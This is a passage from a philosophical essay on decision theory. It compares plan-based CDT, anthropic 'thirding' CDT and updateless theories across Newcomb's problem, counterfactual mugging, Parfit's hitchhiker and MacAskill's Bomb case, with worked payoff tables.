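Newcomb's problem is not trivial if the predictor can see whether the agent has committed, because the initial decision then has a separate effect on the forecast. The only best choice is to commit to taking one box, so a causal agent would pay $300,000 for the contract. If the predictor has already made the forecast, the game is trivial because the initial decision no longer has that effect, and CDT passes the test even though its followers get $1,000. An agent can therefore be content not to commit simply because its chance to commit came after the forecast, as in Meacham's example of a forecast made before the agent was born.

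Meacham's definition of binding already requires what triviality guarantees. If this requirement is read as being about behaviour, it excludes the commitment that causal decision theorists most want to make, which is one that a predictor can see.

Kosoy's result also assumes that the agent ranks whole policies. In Satan's Apple, a commitment affects the outcome only by changing which pieces Eve accepts, but an Eve who applies CDT to one piece at a time would still pay to be bound.

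## Causal theories that favour good plans but still update, 2022 to 2024

An updateless agent has to choose as though it had not seen some of its evidence. Two proposals are meant to get causal agents to follow good plans without this requirement. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, changes how CDT values the acts an agent will perform later. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, change what the agent believes about where it is and keep CDT's way of valuing acts.

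### Two rooms and an envelope

Rothfus was replying to Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), which describes a game against the Frustrater, a reliable predictor who tries to leave people with nothing. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope. The Frustrater predicted her choice and then filled the boxes yesterday.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
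|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

A CDT agent holds the forecast fixed. Whatever probabilities she gives the three forecasts, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of at least $50. She therefore never takes the envelope, and the box she takes is usually empty.

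Spencer then adds an earlier choice between two rooms. Room 1 pays $35 and Room 2 contains the Frustrater's game. His Guaranteed Principle requires a rational agent to prefer a decision with an option that is sure to pay $n over a decision in which every option pays some smaller sum. The rationale is that extra options can't hurt someone who expects to choose well, though they can hurt someone who expects to choose badly, so the principle covers only perfectly rational agents. Room 2 offers a sure $40, so a rational agent should enter it, but a CDT agent enters Room 1.

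She does so because she values the same act in two different ways. Inside Room 2, taking box A is the act under assessment, and she weighs its outcomes by how likely each forecast is. While she is still choosing a room, taking box A is only something she might later do, so she asks how likely she would be to take it if it held the $100. On one set of Spencer's figures, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the $100 is in A, a 40% chance that it is in B, and a 20% chance that each box holds $50. She expects to pick the full box only one time in five. Entering Room 2 is then worth

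0.4 × (0.2 × $100) + 0.4 × (0.2 × $100) + 0.2 × $50 = $26

which is less than $35. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the mismatch in general terms. CDT uses causal probabilities for the options an agent has now, and evidential ones for her future acts, as it would for any other event.

Spencer thinks that someone who knows she would probably pick an empty box is right to choose Room 1 and avoid the boxes. In his view, her mistake is being an agent who needs to avoid them.

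### Valuing later acts causally

Rothfus removes the mismatch by having the agent value present and future acts in the same way. Going by Spencer's discussion of plans, an agent who assesses whole sequences causally values Room 1 at $35, Room 2 followed by the envelope at $40, and Room 2 followed by the better of the two boxes at $50 or more. She therefore enters Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires. Spencer had considered and rejected this solution because he thinks an agent choosing between rooms can only choose a room.

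The repair makes her consistent but may not make her richer. If she enters Room 2 and then takes a box, she leaves with $26 on average by Spencer's figures, when she could have had $35. The evidential estimate she has stopped using had protected her from this loss. A committed causalist can reply that this estimate was never relevant to what her choice would bring about. This is the usual causalist reply in Newcomb's problem, and those who accept it there will accept it here.

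Rothfus himself identifies a different drawback. Valuing both present and future acts causally satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem but not in every problem. An invented case shows one way it could violate the principle. Suppose a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will enter Room 2, which now holds an envelope with $40 and a single box. The box contains $100 if the predictor forecast that she would enter, and nothing otherwise. She begins with a 10% credence that it forecast she would enter. Once inside, she would take her presence as evidence of that forecast, raise her credence to 90% and choose the box. But by her present credences the box is worth only $10. If she values Room 2 by what she expects to do there, she goes into Room 1 for $35 and passes up a sure $40. This happens even though she values every act causally, because her credences will change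 when she acts.

Rothfus had earlier proposed to rule out such changes with a principle called Autonomy, which he defends in his dissertation (summarised in his *Academic CV*). Under this principle, a rational agent takes her acts to be evidence only for what they cause. He proves that causal agents who satisfy it are dynamically consistent, meaning that their own attitudes never stop them from carrying out a plan that was best at the start. The principle is demanding, though, because an agent who has watched a predictor get a thousand people right would have to believe that her own choice is no evidence about the forecast. *Subjective Causality* (2024) suggests that the way a causalist represents acts also matters. According to its discussion, agents who use Pearl's interventions can be expected to be consistent over a sequence of them, but some of this consistency is lost in models like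 Lewis's.

Solomon thinks causalists can answer Spencer without any theory of plans, by allowing for aversion to risk. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability, and the agent is 25% confident that the Frustrater forecast A, 25% that he forecast B and 50% that he forecast the envelope. Each box is then worth 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, so she takes the envelope, which holds $40. Knowing this in advance, she also enters Room 2. However, this answer depends on her credences. If she were sure the Frustrater had forecast the envelope, she would know that each box held $50, and she would take a box however averse to risk she was.

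### Plans from now on and policies from the prior

An agent that evaluates plans for the rest of its life uses its current credences and considers only the acts still ahead of it, whereas a cohesive agent ranks strategies for its whole life by its initial credences. When only one choice is left, as in Newcomb's problem after the forecast, a plan is a single act, and the plan-based agent takes both boxes. It also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen tails.

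The two approaches also differ over sequences of choices, as in a case Spencer calls Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and a debt of $50 if the forecast was that she would take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and she initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold the $50 or the debt. The last column gives the average result if the forecast varies with her plan.

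| Plan | Opaque box +$50 | Opaque box −$50 | Value at even credences | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 | −$25 | $55 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 | $35 | −$45 |

An agent who ranks plans by her current credences starts with the last plan, worth $35, and takes both boxes. She then has evidence that the predictor forecast this, so she revises her plan and bets that the forecast was right. She is certain to lose $15, when another plan would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

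Suppose instead that she follows the causal version of Meacham's rule on the behaviour reading and starts with the same even credences. She keeps to the plan worth $35 and loses $45 on average. On the disposition reading, if the forecast is made late enough, she takes one box, bets that the forecast was right, and gains $55 on average. Not updating therefore leaves her worse off here unless she also treats her policy as a cause of the forecast.

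Spencer doesn't regard the sure loss of $15 as irrational. He compares the agent at the two stages to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom chooses well given her own credences. He thinks this defence fails in Two Rooms, where the agent values every plan involving Room 2 at more than $35 at both stages.

Control over a whole plan can even be a disadvantage, because, as Schwarz puts it in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a choice between whole plans comes with worse options. He changes the case so that the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The bets are as before, and the agent may also let a coin decide which boxes to take. The predictor always foresees her choice but cannot foresee how the coin lands. An agent that decides one step at a time can take one box, bet that the forecast was right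 and collect $125. An agent choosing a whole plan cannot settle on this one, because once she expects to take one box, "both boxes, bet wrong" seems to be worth $175. The only plan that still looks best when she expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong, which earns her $75 on average.

In a comment on the post, Dmitri Gallow described a case in which an agent loses money by making a new plan at each stage. She chooses one of three boxes and may later pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the sequence. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with and left it empty, putting $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. At the second stage, exchanging is worth $40 more than keeping the box, however confident she is that she will keep it. So she pays $60 for a box that she could have chosen for nothing. A cohesive agent never does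 this, because every strategy that ends with an exchange has a cheaper alternative that ends with the same box. Schwarz replied that keeping the box is right if the predictor can't foresee how the agent's initial indecision will be resolved, but he found the case worrying if the predictor can.

Satan's Apple causes the same difficulty, since an Eve who makes a new plan for each piece never stops.

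### An agent that might be the prediction

Cooper and colleagues' approach uses neither plans nor a prior from before the observations. It starts from the thought that a good way to predict an agent is to run a simulation of it. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes may then be the real one, or it may be the simulation, and it cannot tell which. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. In reality it only forgoes $1,000. An agent that gives each possibility a credence of one half calculates that one-boxing is better by

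0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and takes one box for purely causal reasons. Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others had suggested this before. The argument assumes that a simulated agent would care how much money the real one gets.

On the disposition reading of cohesive decision theory, one policy influences both the prediction and the real choice. Here, as Cooper and colleagues point out, the agent influences only one of them. The question is then how likely the agent is to be inside the prediction, rather than whether the policy causes the prediction.

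That likelihood is less obvious when the predictor is fallible. A predictor might, for example, be right 75% of the time because it tosses a fair coin to decide how to predict. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and bases its prediction on what the simulation does. Counting the simulated choice, the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a sleeper is woken once or twice depending on a coin and cannot remember earlier awakenings. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe when she wakes. "Thirders" set credences in proportion to the expected number of awakenings of each kind. "Halfers" keep their credence in each coin outcome at one half and divide the tails half between its two awakenings.

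| Where the agent might be | Thirder's credence | Halfer's credence | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice, coin landed heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | −$1,000 |
| Real choice, coin landed tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$1,000 |
| Simulation, coin landed tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | +$1,000,000 |

One-boxing is better by about $332,667 for a thirder and by $249,250 for a halfer, so both take one box. In advance, a one-boxing policy is worth $750,000 and a two-boxing policy $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The thirder's figure is this difference divided by 1.5, the expected number of choices, so a thirder always prefers the policy that is better in advance. A halfer may not, for example if the prize were only $2,500. One-boxing would then still be better in advance by $250, and a thirder would expect to gain about $167 from it, but a halfer would expect to lose $125 and would take both boxes. This is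 why Cooper and colleagues build on thirding.

The method also changes what an agent learns in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent being told "tails" if the coin lands heads. An agent that hears "tails" may then be real, in a world where the coin landed tails, or simulated, in a world where it landed heads. A thirder gives each possibility one half, so paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50. Paying has the same value when judged in advance, even though the agent has now updated on everything it heard.

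### Beliefs without simulations

Many predictors don't run simulations. Cooper and colleagues therefore consider "dependants", meaning anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. A dependence function gives the probability of each of the dependant's possible actions under each policy the agent might have. For the 75% predictor, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p.

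They first find that one can treat a dependant as if it ran simulations, each sampling one act from the agent's policy, exactly when the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. Such polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but the number of imagined simulations may have to grow without limit as the approximation improves. If the function is differentiable, a finite number of simulations can match it near the policy the agent expects to follow, which is enough because CDT considers only a change to the present act.

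Their more general method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", does not use simulations. It gives each dependant a weight, which is roughly the number of copies of the agent it counts as, and a rule for what the dependant would do if the agent were that dependant and chose a given act. Together, these must match the rate at which the dependant's behaviour changes with the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being at a given point in the problem is proportional to the weight times the expected number of times that point occurs.

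A weight of 1 works for the 75% predictor. The agent has a credence of one half that it is the forecast, and supposes that, if so, one-boxing would fill the box with probability 0.75 and two-boxing with probability 0.25. One-boxing is better by 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500. This is half its advantage when judged in advance, because the weights add up to 2.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence functions are differentiable, a CDT agent with these beliefs can settle on a policy π₀ exactly when

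∂E[u | π₀] / ∂π₀(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

In words, shifting the policy slightly towards any act would not raise the policy's expected utility, as judged in advance. The best policy always meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would improve it. The agent must be able to randomise among finitely many acts, the problem must be certain to end, and each random choice must be independent of the others once the policies are fixed.

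"Judged in advance" is meant evidentially here, because the expected utility is conditional on the agent's policy. This judgement matches a causal one only from a standpoint early enough that all the dependence is causal.

The result doesn't extend to dependence functions that jump. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem with such a function in which no reasonable beliefs about its own location lead a CDT agent to the best policy. They call beliefs reasonable when the agent gives some credence to being an exact copy that may exist and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

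### A permitted policy may not be the one chosen

The theorem shows that a causal agent can settle on the best policy, but not that it will. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is the only one the agent can settle on, because expected winnings rise steadily with the probability of one-boxing, and only one-boxing with certainty meets the condition.

A more complicated prisoner's dilemma shows how wide the gap can be. Dorothea decides once, while her twin Theodora decides twice and forgets the first decision before making the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea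 before each decision and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. A thirder in Dorothea's position has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations.

Dorothea's expected payoff in advance is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and CDT allows her to settle on any of three policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff judged in advance |
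|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best and the middle one is the worst. If Dorothea expects to cooperate 36% of the time, cooperating and defecting seem equally good to her, so she has no reason to change. Under CDT, she considers only whether a different act now would help, given how she behaves everywhere else. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines CDT the same way for players who forget their earlier moves, so a deviation at the present point does not change the player's moves at other points.

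The same limitation affects agents that make different observations, since Cooper and colleagues hold the policy for every other observation fixed. In Kosoy's three-button problem, a CDT agent with these beliefs can therefore still get stuck on the button that pays $3.

### What each route needs

These theories give different verdicts because their agents need different things to reach a decision. A plan-based agent needs a set of plans and a view about which of them it would carry out. An agent using Cooper and colleagues' method needs beliefs about whether it is itself the prediction. A cohesive agent needs a prior and, on the disposition reading, an initial time.

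| | Plan-based CDT | CDT with beliefs about being the prediction | Causal cohesive theory, disposition reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, forecast during the agent's life | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, forecast before the agent's birth | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Pay | Pay, if the forecast came after the initial time |
| Twins with no common origin | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

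Plan-based CDT keeps all four ordinary causal verdicts and changes only what an agent does when it still has several choices to make. The verdicts in the middle column all match FDT's, but they depend on the agent actually having the beliefs the method assigns. Someone who knows that a predictor examined only a DNA sample has little reason to think she might be that sample. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whatever that thing is made of.

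They accept that an agent may give some credence to being in situations where she would naturally have seen something else. The method allows this because, if twins wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is, and a CDT agent who took this into account would defect. The agent still updates in a formal sense, but seeing her own shoes no longer rules out that she is the other twin.

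The smoking lesion raises the opposite worry, that the method covers too much. The theorem applies to anything that varies with the agent's policy, even if only by correlation. If the modeller counts the lesion as a dependant, the agent gives some credence to being the lesion and abstains from smoking, as under EDT. To get the causal verdict, the modeller must exclude the lesion but include the predictor, and nothing in the mathematics justifies treating them differently.

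## Should beliefs the agent no longer holds decide the act?

An updateless agent has to rank its options by beliefs it has given up, so it can choose an act it knows will leave it worse off. This is the main objection to updateless theories, and it applies to the evidential and logical versions as well as the causal one. The causal agents that Rothfus and Cooper et al. describe don't have to rank their options this way.

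When Meacham presented cohesive decision theory, several people objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that this complaint is hard to turn into an argument. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the critic has assumed that standard decision theory is right. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already reasonable. If the critic is asking why anyone should believe the theory, Meacham again points to how intuitive its advice is.

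The charge of begging the question works only against a critic who relies on the whole of standard theory. The philosopher William MacAskill needs only a much weaker principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, which he proposes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). It says that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. The principle doesn't mention expected utility, and both CDT and EDT satisfy it. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging violates it, because she knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will cost her $5 and gain her nothing.

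Meacham's other answer makes his theory depend on intuitions about cases. So a case where the theory gives terrible advice counts against it, just as Satan's Apple counts in its favour.

MacAskill also gives a simpler example, which fails. Someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that a theory that judges by the prior would tell her to choose avocado. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied in the comments that a policy can depend on what she learns. Suppose she initially thought it 70% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado then has an expected value of 0.7, always choosing hummus has 0.3, and choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has 1, so the theory tells her to choose hummus. To challenge an updateless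 theory, a critic needs a case where what the agent would do on one observation affects how she fares on another.

### An earlier time or less evidence

Barnett follows Preston Greene in distinguishing evaluation from an earlier standpoint from evaluation on less evidence. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene points out that standard decision theory privileges the time of decision. An agent could instead ask what her policy has caused since it began, while still using everything she now knows.

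The two changes have different effects. The table assumes the predictor makes its forecast after the agent's policy begins. The last column refers to MacAskill's Bomb case, described below, in which the agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box.

| Standpoint | Evidence used | Newcomb | Mugging, after tails | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | Current | Both boxes | Refuse | Right |
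| Start of the policy | Current | One box | Refuse | Right |
| Start of the policy | What she had then | One box | Pay | Left |

The agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem has no relevant evidence to set aside, so someone who finds one-boxing compelling can accept the middle row and refuse to pay the mugger. Barnett's theory belongs in the bottom row because its agents ignore what they observed after the policy began, a rule that needs a defence beyond the appeal of one-boxing.

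### Barnett's defence of ignoring observations

One objection is that other people could exploit such an agent. A psychologist could keep tossing a coin until it lands tails, then present the agent with the mugging and collect $5 at no risk. Barnett answers that this would be a different decision problem. If the psychologist never intended to pay anyone, a policy of paying loses money, so the theory recommends refusing.

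The answer is correct, but it offers little protection to an agent who can't tell the two problems apart. Let c be her prior probability that the offer is genuine. Paying is then better than refusing by

c × $499,997.50 − (1 − c) × $5

which is positive if c is more than about one in 100,000. She will therefore pay almost anyone who tells the story well. A CDT agent who knows that the coin landed tails has no such weakness.

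The other worry is the original objection that it seems irrational to give weight to a possibility one knows to be false. Barnett accepts this consequence and admits to having no compelling argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. Barnett instead bases the defence on Parfit's hitchhiker, where ignoring an observation seems to be an advantage.

The hitchhiker is safe in the city. If she treated her rescue as settled, paying the driver would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, even if her policy had caused the rescue. Under Barnett's theory, she doesn't condition on having arrived, so she still weighs the possibility of dying in the desert, and she pays. The driver foresees this and picks her up. CDT and EDT agents can't convincingly promise to pay, so he leaves them behind. Barnett concludes that not conditioning on such observations is a virtue, because it lets an agent give reliable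 assurances without any special ability to bind herself.

The hitchhiker case shows that being someone who will pay is valuable. It supports updatelessness less strongly, because Gauthier's account also favors paying, but only if keeping a commitment leaves the agent better off than never having made it. The hitchhiker meets this condition because she is $1,000 poorer but alive. Someone who pays the mugger after tails does not meet it, so an agent can consistently pay the driver and refuse the mugger.

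MacAskill assesses the disposition separately from the act. What he calls global CDT applies CDT to anything that can be assessed, including characters and rules as well as acts. On this view, the right disposition for the hitchhiker is to keep her promises, and the right act in the city is to keep the money. If she pays, a rational disposition has led her to act irrationally. Barnett would reject this split, but that brings back the question of whether the hitchhiker can still choose a procedure that the driver has already examined.

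In 2026, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog introduced a case with the same structure as the hitchhiker but no promise, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time forecasts whether a particular sleeper, thirty years after waking, would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He wakes her only if he forecasts that she would. She woke thirty years ago. Should she now cut off her leg?

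Suppose, using invented values, that waking is worth $1,000,000 to her and losing the leg is as bad as losing $200,000. A policy of cutting scores 0.999 × $800,000 = $799,200, and a policy of refusing scores 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Bentham's Bulldog aims the case at FDT, but it is also a problem for the causal version of Meacham's theory on the disposition reading, because the predictor made his forecast during her life and her disposition could have influenced it. On the behaviour reading, she keeps the leg.

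Many people who would pay the driver will refuse to do this. Their reason for paying may therefore be a promise or a debt to the driver, rather than that paying belongs to the best policy. But the injury is gruesome enough to distort the comparison. A fairer question is whether she should burn $1,000 in cash thirty years after waking. Burning the money still looks less obviously right than paying the driver in the city, because nobody receives the money and nobody is relying on her word.

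### Bomb

MacAskill's main case against FDT involves two open boxes, one of which the agent must take. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she forecast that the agent would take Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she told the agent that she had forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

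CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's procedure had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same and the box would have been empty.

For updateless CDT, the answer depends on how one supposes a policy and when the predictor ran her simulation. Let B be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death, and b the prior probability of a bomb. Assume the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and that an agent who sees no bomb takes Left for free.

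| Reading | Take Left despite the bomb | Take Right on seeing the bomb | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | −b × B | −b × $100 | Right |
| Disposition, forecast before the initial time | −b × B | −b × $100 | Right |
| Disposition, forecast after the initial time | −B ÷ 10²⁴ | About −$100 | Left, unless B is more than $10²⁶ |

If the predictor died before the agent was born, the causal version of Meacham's theory avoids MacAskill's objection on both readings. The evidential version still recommends Left, because following a policy is evidence about the forecast no matter when the predictor made it. Under Barnett's theory, an AI agent should take Left if the predictor ran its original code, however long ago.

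The causal version avoids recommending that the agent burn to death to save $100 only because of when the prediction was made. If the predictor had run her simulation when the agent was a child, the disposition reading would recommend it. The agent can see the bomb in both cases, so anyone who finds this advice absurd is unlikely to be reassured that it applies only to recent predictions.

### Replies to Bomb

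Much of this argument is in essays and blog posts. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, published his objections on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In their journal article, Isaacs and Levinstein mention possible flaws in cohesive and functional decision theory but do not specify them.

Demski replies to MacAskill that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite method for getting agents into it. He calls this method the problem's "construction" and thinks we should judge agents by how well they do under it. In Bomb, about one in a trillion trillion agents who would take Left despite a bomb will see a bomb and burn, and the others will each save $100. Nearly all the agents who would take Right will see a bomb and pay the $100. On this view, the agent who burns is like a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost.

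The comparison with a gambler is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't get the stake back, whereas the agent can still pay $100 to walk away. Demski can reply that the predictor plants bombs for exactly those agents who are prepared to walk away. That is a good reason to want to be a different kind of agent before the forecast, but the agent facing the bomb still needs a reason to take Left.

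Both sides claim that their agents get more utility, and each is right about a different group. Among all the agents the predictor examines, those who would take Left do better on average. Bentham's Bulldog points out that among those who see a bomb, followers of CDT and EDT do better because they survive. Choosing which group to count amounts to choosing between the prior and the updated beliefs, so comparing payoffs can't settle the dispute. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) similarly argues that the riches EDT's followers get in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate the theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

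*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) relies on subjunctive dependence to defend FDT, so a defender of updateless CDT can't use its argument.

Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theories are about which choices are rational when one makes them, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version objected that this wins the argument by definition. The reader has a point, since a definition can't show that the act should be judged separately from the policy. But defenders of FDT have to show that the two should not be judged separately, and the value of the policy alone doesn't show that.

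Bentham's Bulldog also complains that FDT is too vague to recommend anything. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* answers this complaint with its more precise variant, but that doesn't answer the objection from Bomb, which is that FDT gives a clear recommendation and the recommendation is wrong.

Another essay from 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, concedes that taking Left may be irrational. It asks readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. The essay calls Meacham's theory FDT's closest academic relative, but finds it unattractive because it implies that burning to death is rational. It also rejects MacAskill's global CDT, partly because an agent who has already learned how a deterministic coin landed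 would see no benefit in a disposition to pay the mugger.

The essay calls the great commitment tautologically good. It is a tautology that one should have made the commitments that would have been good to make, but it doesn't follow that an agent should now commit to all of them. If the predictor has already made her forecast, a causal agent gains nothing by committing to Left and risks burning. Son-of-CDT has the same limit. The essay replies that nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true of ordinary life, but in Bomb the predictor has already made her forecast.

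### Caring about this person, here

Wei Dai thinks one version of Bomb does count against applying his updateless decision theory to humans. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, he points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes Left. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. The agent's response to seeing a bomb didn't affect the forecast, so Dai's theory also recommends Right.

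If the simulation sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right.

Dai's theory cannot express this preference. Its utility function assigns values to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which person in it is "me". An agent following the theory therefore has to care about what happens to its copies. Philosophers call values that depend on which person is "me" "indexical". Dai thinks people plausibly have such values but sees little sense in giving them to an AI system. He has suggested that academic philosophers may be less receptive to updateless theories because they take indexical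 values for granted.

Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that Right was now the rational choice given her values. He didn't know how to reply to her without showing that something is wrong with indexical values.

Dai's explanation works best when the predictor runs a simulation and the agent might be that simulation. In counterfactual mugging, and in a version of Bomb where the predictor studies brain scans, no copy of the agent need exist. The person who would have gained had things gone differently is the agent herself. She may care about her whole life and nobody else's, and still see no reason to burn for the sake of a life she knows she isn't living. Indexical values can explain her reluctance only if they are tied to what actually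 happens as well as to a particular person. Otherwise the objection is that she is using probabilities she knows are out of date.

### Which prior?

Even someone who accepts that old beliefs should decide the act has to say which old beliefs. In the version of counterfactual mugging with $100 at stake and a $150 reward, an agent should pay if her initial credence in heads was above 40%. Two agents might now agree about everything, including that the coin landed tails, though one used to think heads was 50% likely and the other 20%. The first should pay and the second should refuse, because they used to disagree about the coin.

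Using ur-priors, as Meacham prefers, removes this difference if everyone ought to have the same ones. But a prior from before all evidence has to leave room for strange possibilities. Suppose it allows for a second predictor, who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger in exactly this situation. Let m be the prior probability of the mugger's game and r the prior probability of the second predictor's. With the usual stakes, and with both predictors making their forecasts after the initial time, paying is better than refusing by

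m × $499,997.50 − r × $1,000,000

so the agent should pay only if r is less than about half of m. If she later finds conclusive evidence that the second predictor does not exist, this doesn't change the ranking. She may refuse the mugger for the sake of a reward that she knows nobody is offering.

Mathematical facts raise a different problem. The mugger could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of π, with even for heads and odd for tails. Meacham represents credences as probabilities over possible worlds, and the digit is the same in every possible world. If the digit is odd, an agent gives heads a probability of zero before seeing any evidence, and so refuses to pay. To treat this case like an ordinary coin toss, the agent needs a prior that leaves some mathematical facts uncertain.

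Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an agent that uses its early beliefs to choose how it will act on what it learns later. The agent runs a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent can run it up to stage n, but it chooses its policy at a much earlier stage, f(n). If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, for example, an agent that can reach stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at about stage 14. The policy then takes the beliefs from stage n as input and selects an act.

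The agent pays the mugger if it cannot compute the digit by stage f(n). If it chooses its policy earlier, it also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but its beliefs at that stage are worse. A commenter suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging or decide what to do about it. The agent therefore has to wait until its beliefs are sensible but choose before it learns whatever it should not take into account. Demski has no principled way to find that moment and calls his method "a dirty trick".

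One of his examples shows how early an agent may have to choose its policy. A programmer examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. For the agent to plant flowers, it must choose its policy while it is still uncertain whether it exists. Demski notes that this may be impossible if its starting information includes facts about itself. Barnett's causal theory recommends planting even if the agent is certain that it exists, because the code that the programmer examined is the agent's policy.

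In a later exchange under the post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which very early beliefs would decide how to use slightly later ones, and those would decide how to use the final ones. Demski preferred to consult human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. He thought an AI system that ignored too much might hand control to beings that people don't believe exist, much as the second predictor controls the agent above. One that ignored too little might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

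Martín Soto replied that extra stages give the agent more protection against learning too much, but also more opportunities to make silly decisions based on ignorant early beliefs. He argued that no general method can avoid this trade-off, because an agent can't know in advance which information to use without having already thought about all of it, unless it happened to start with the right prior.
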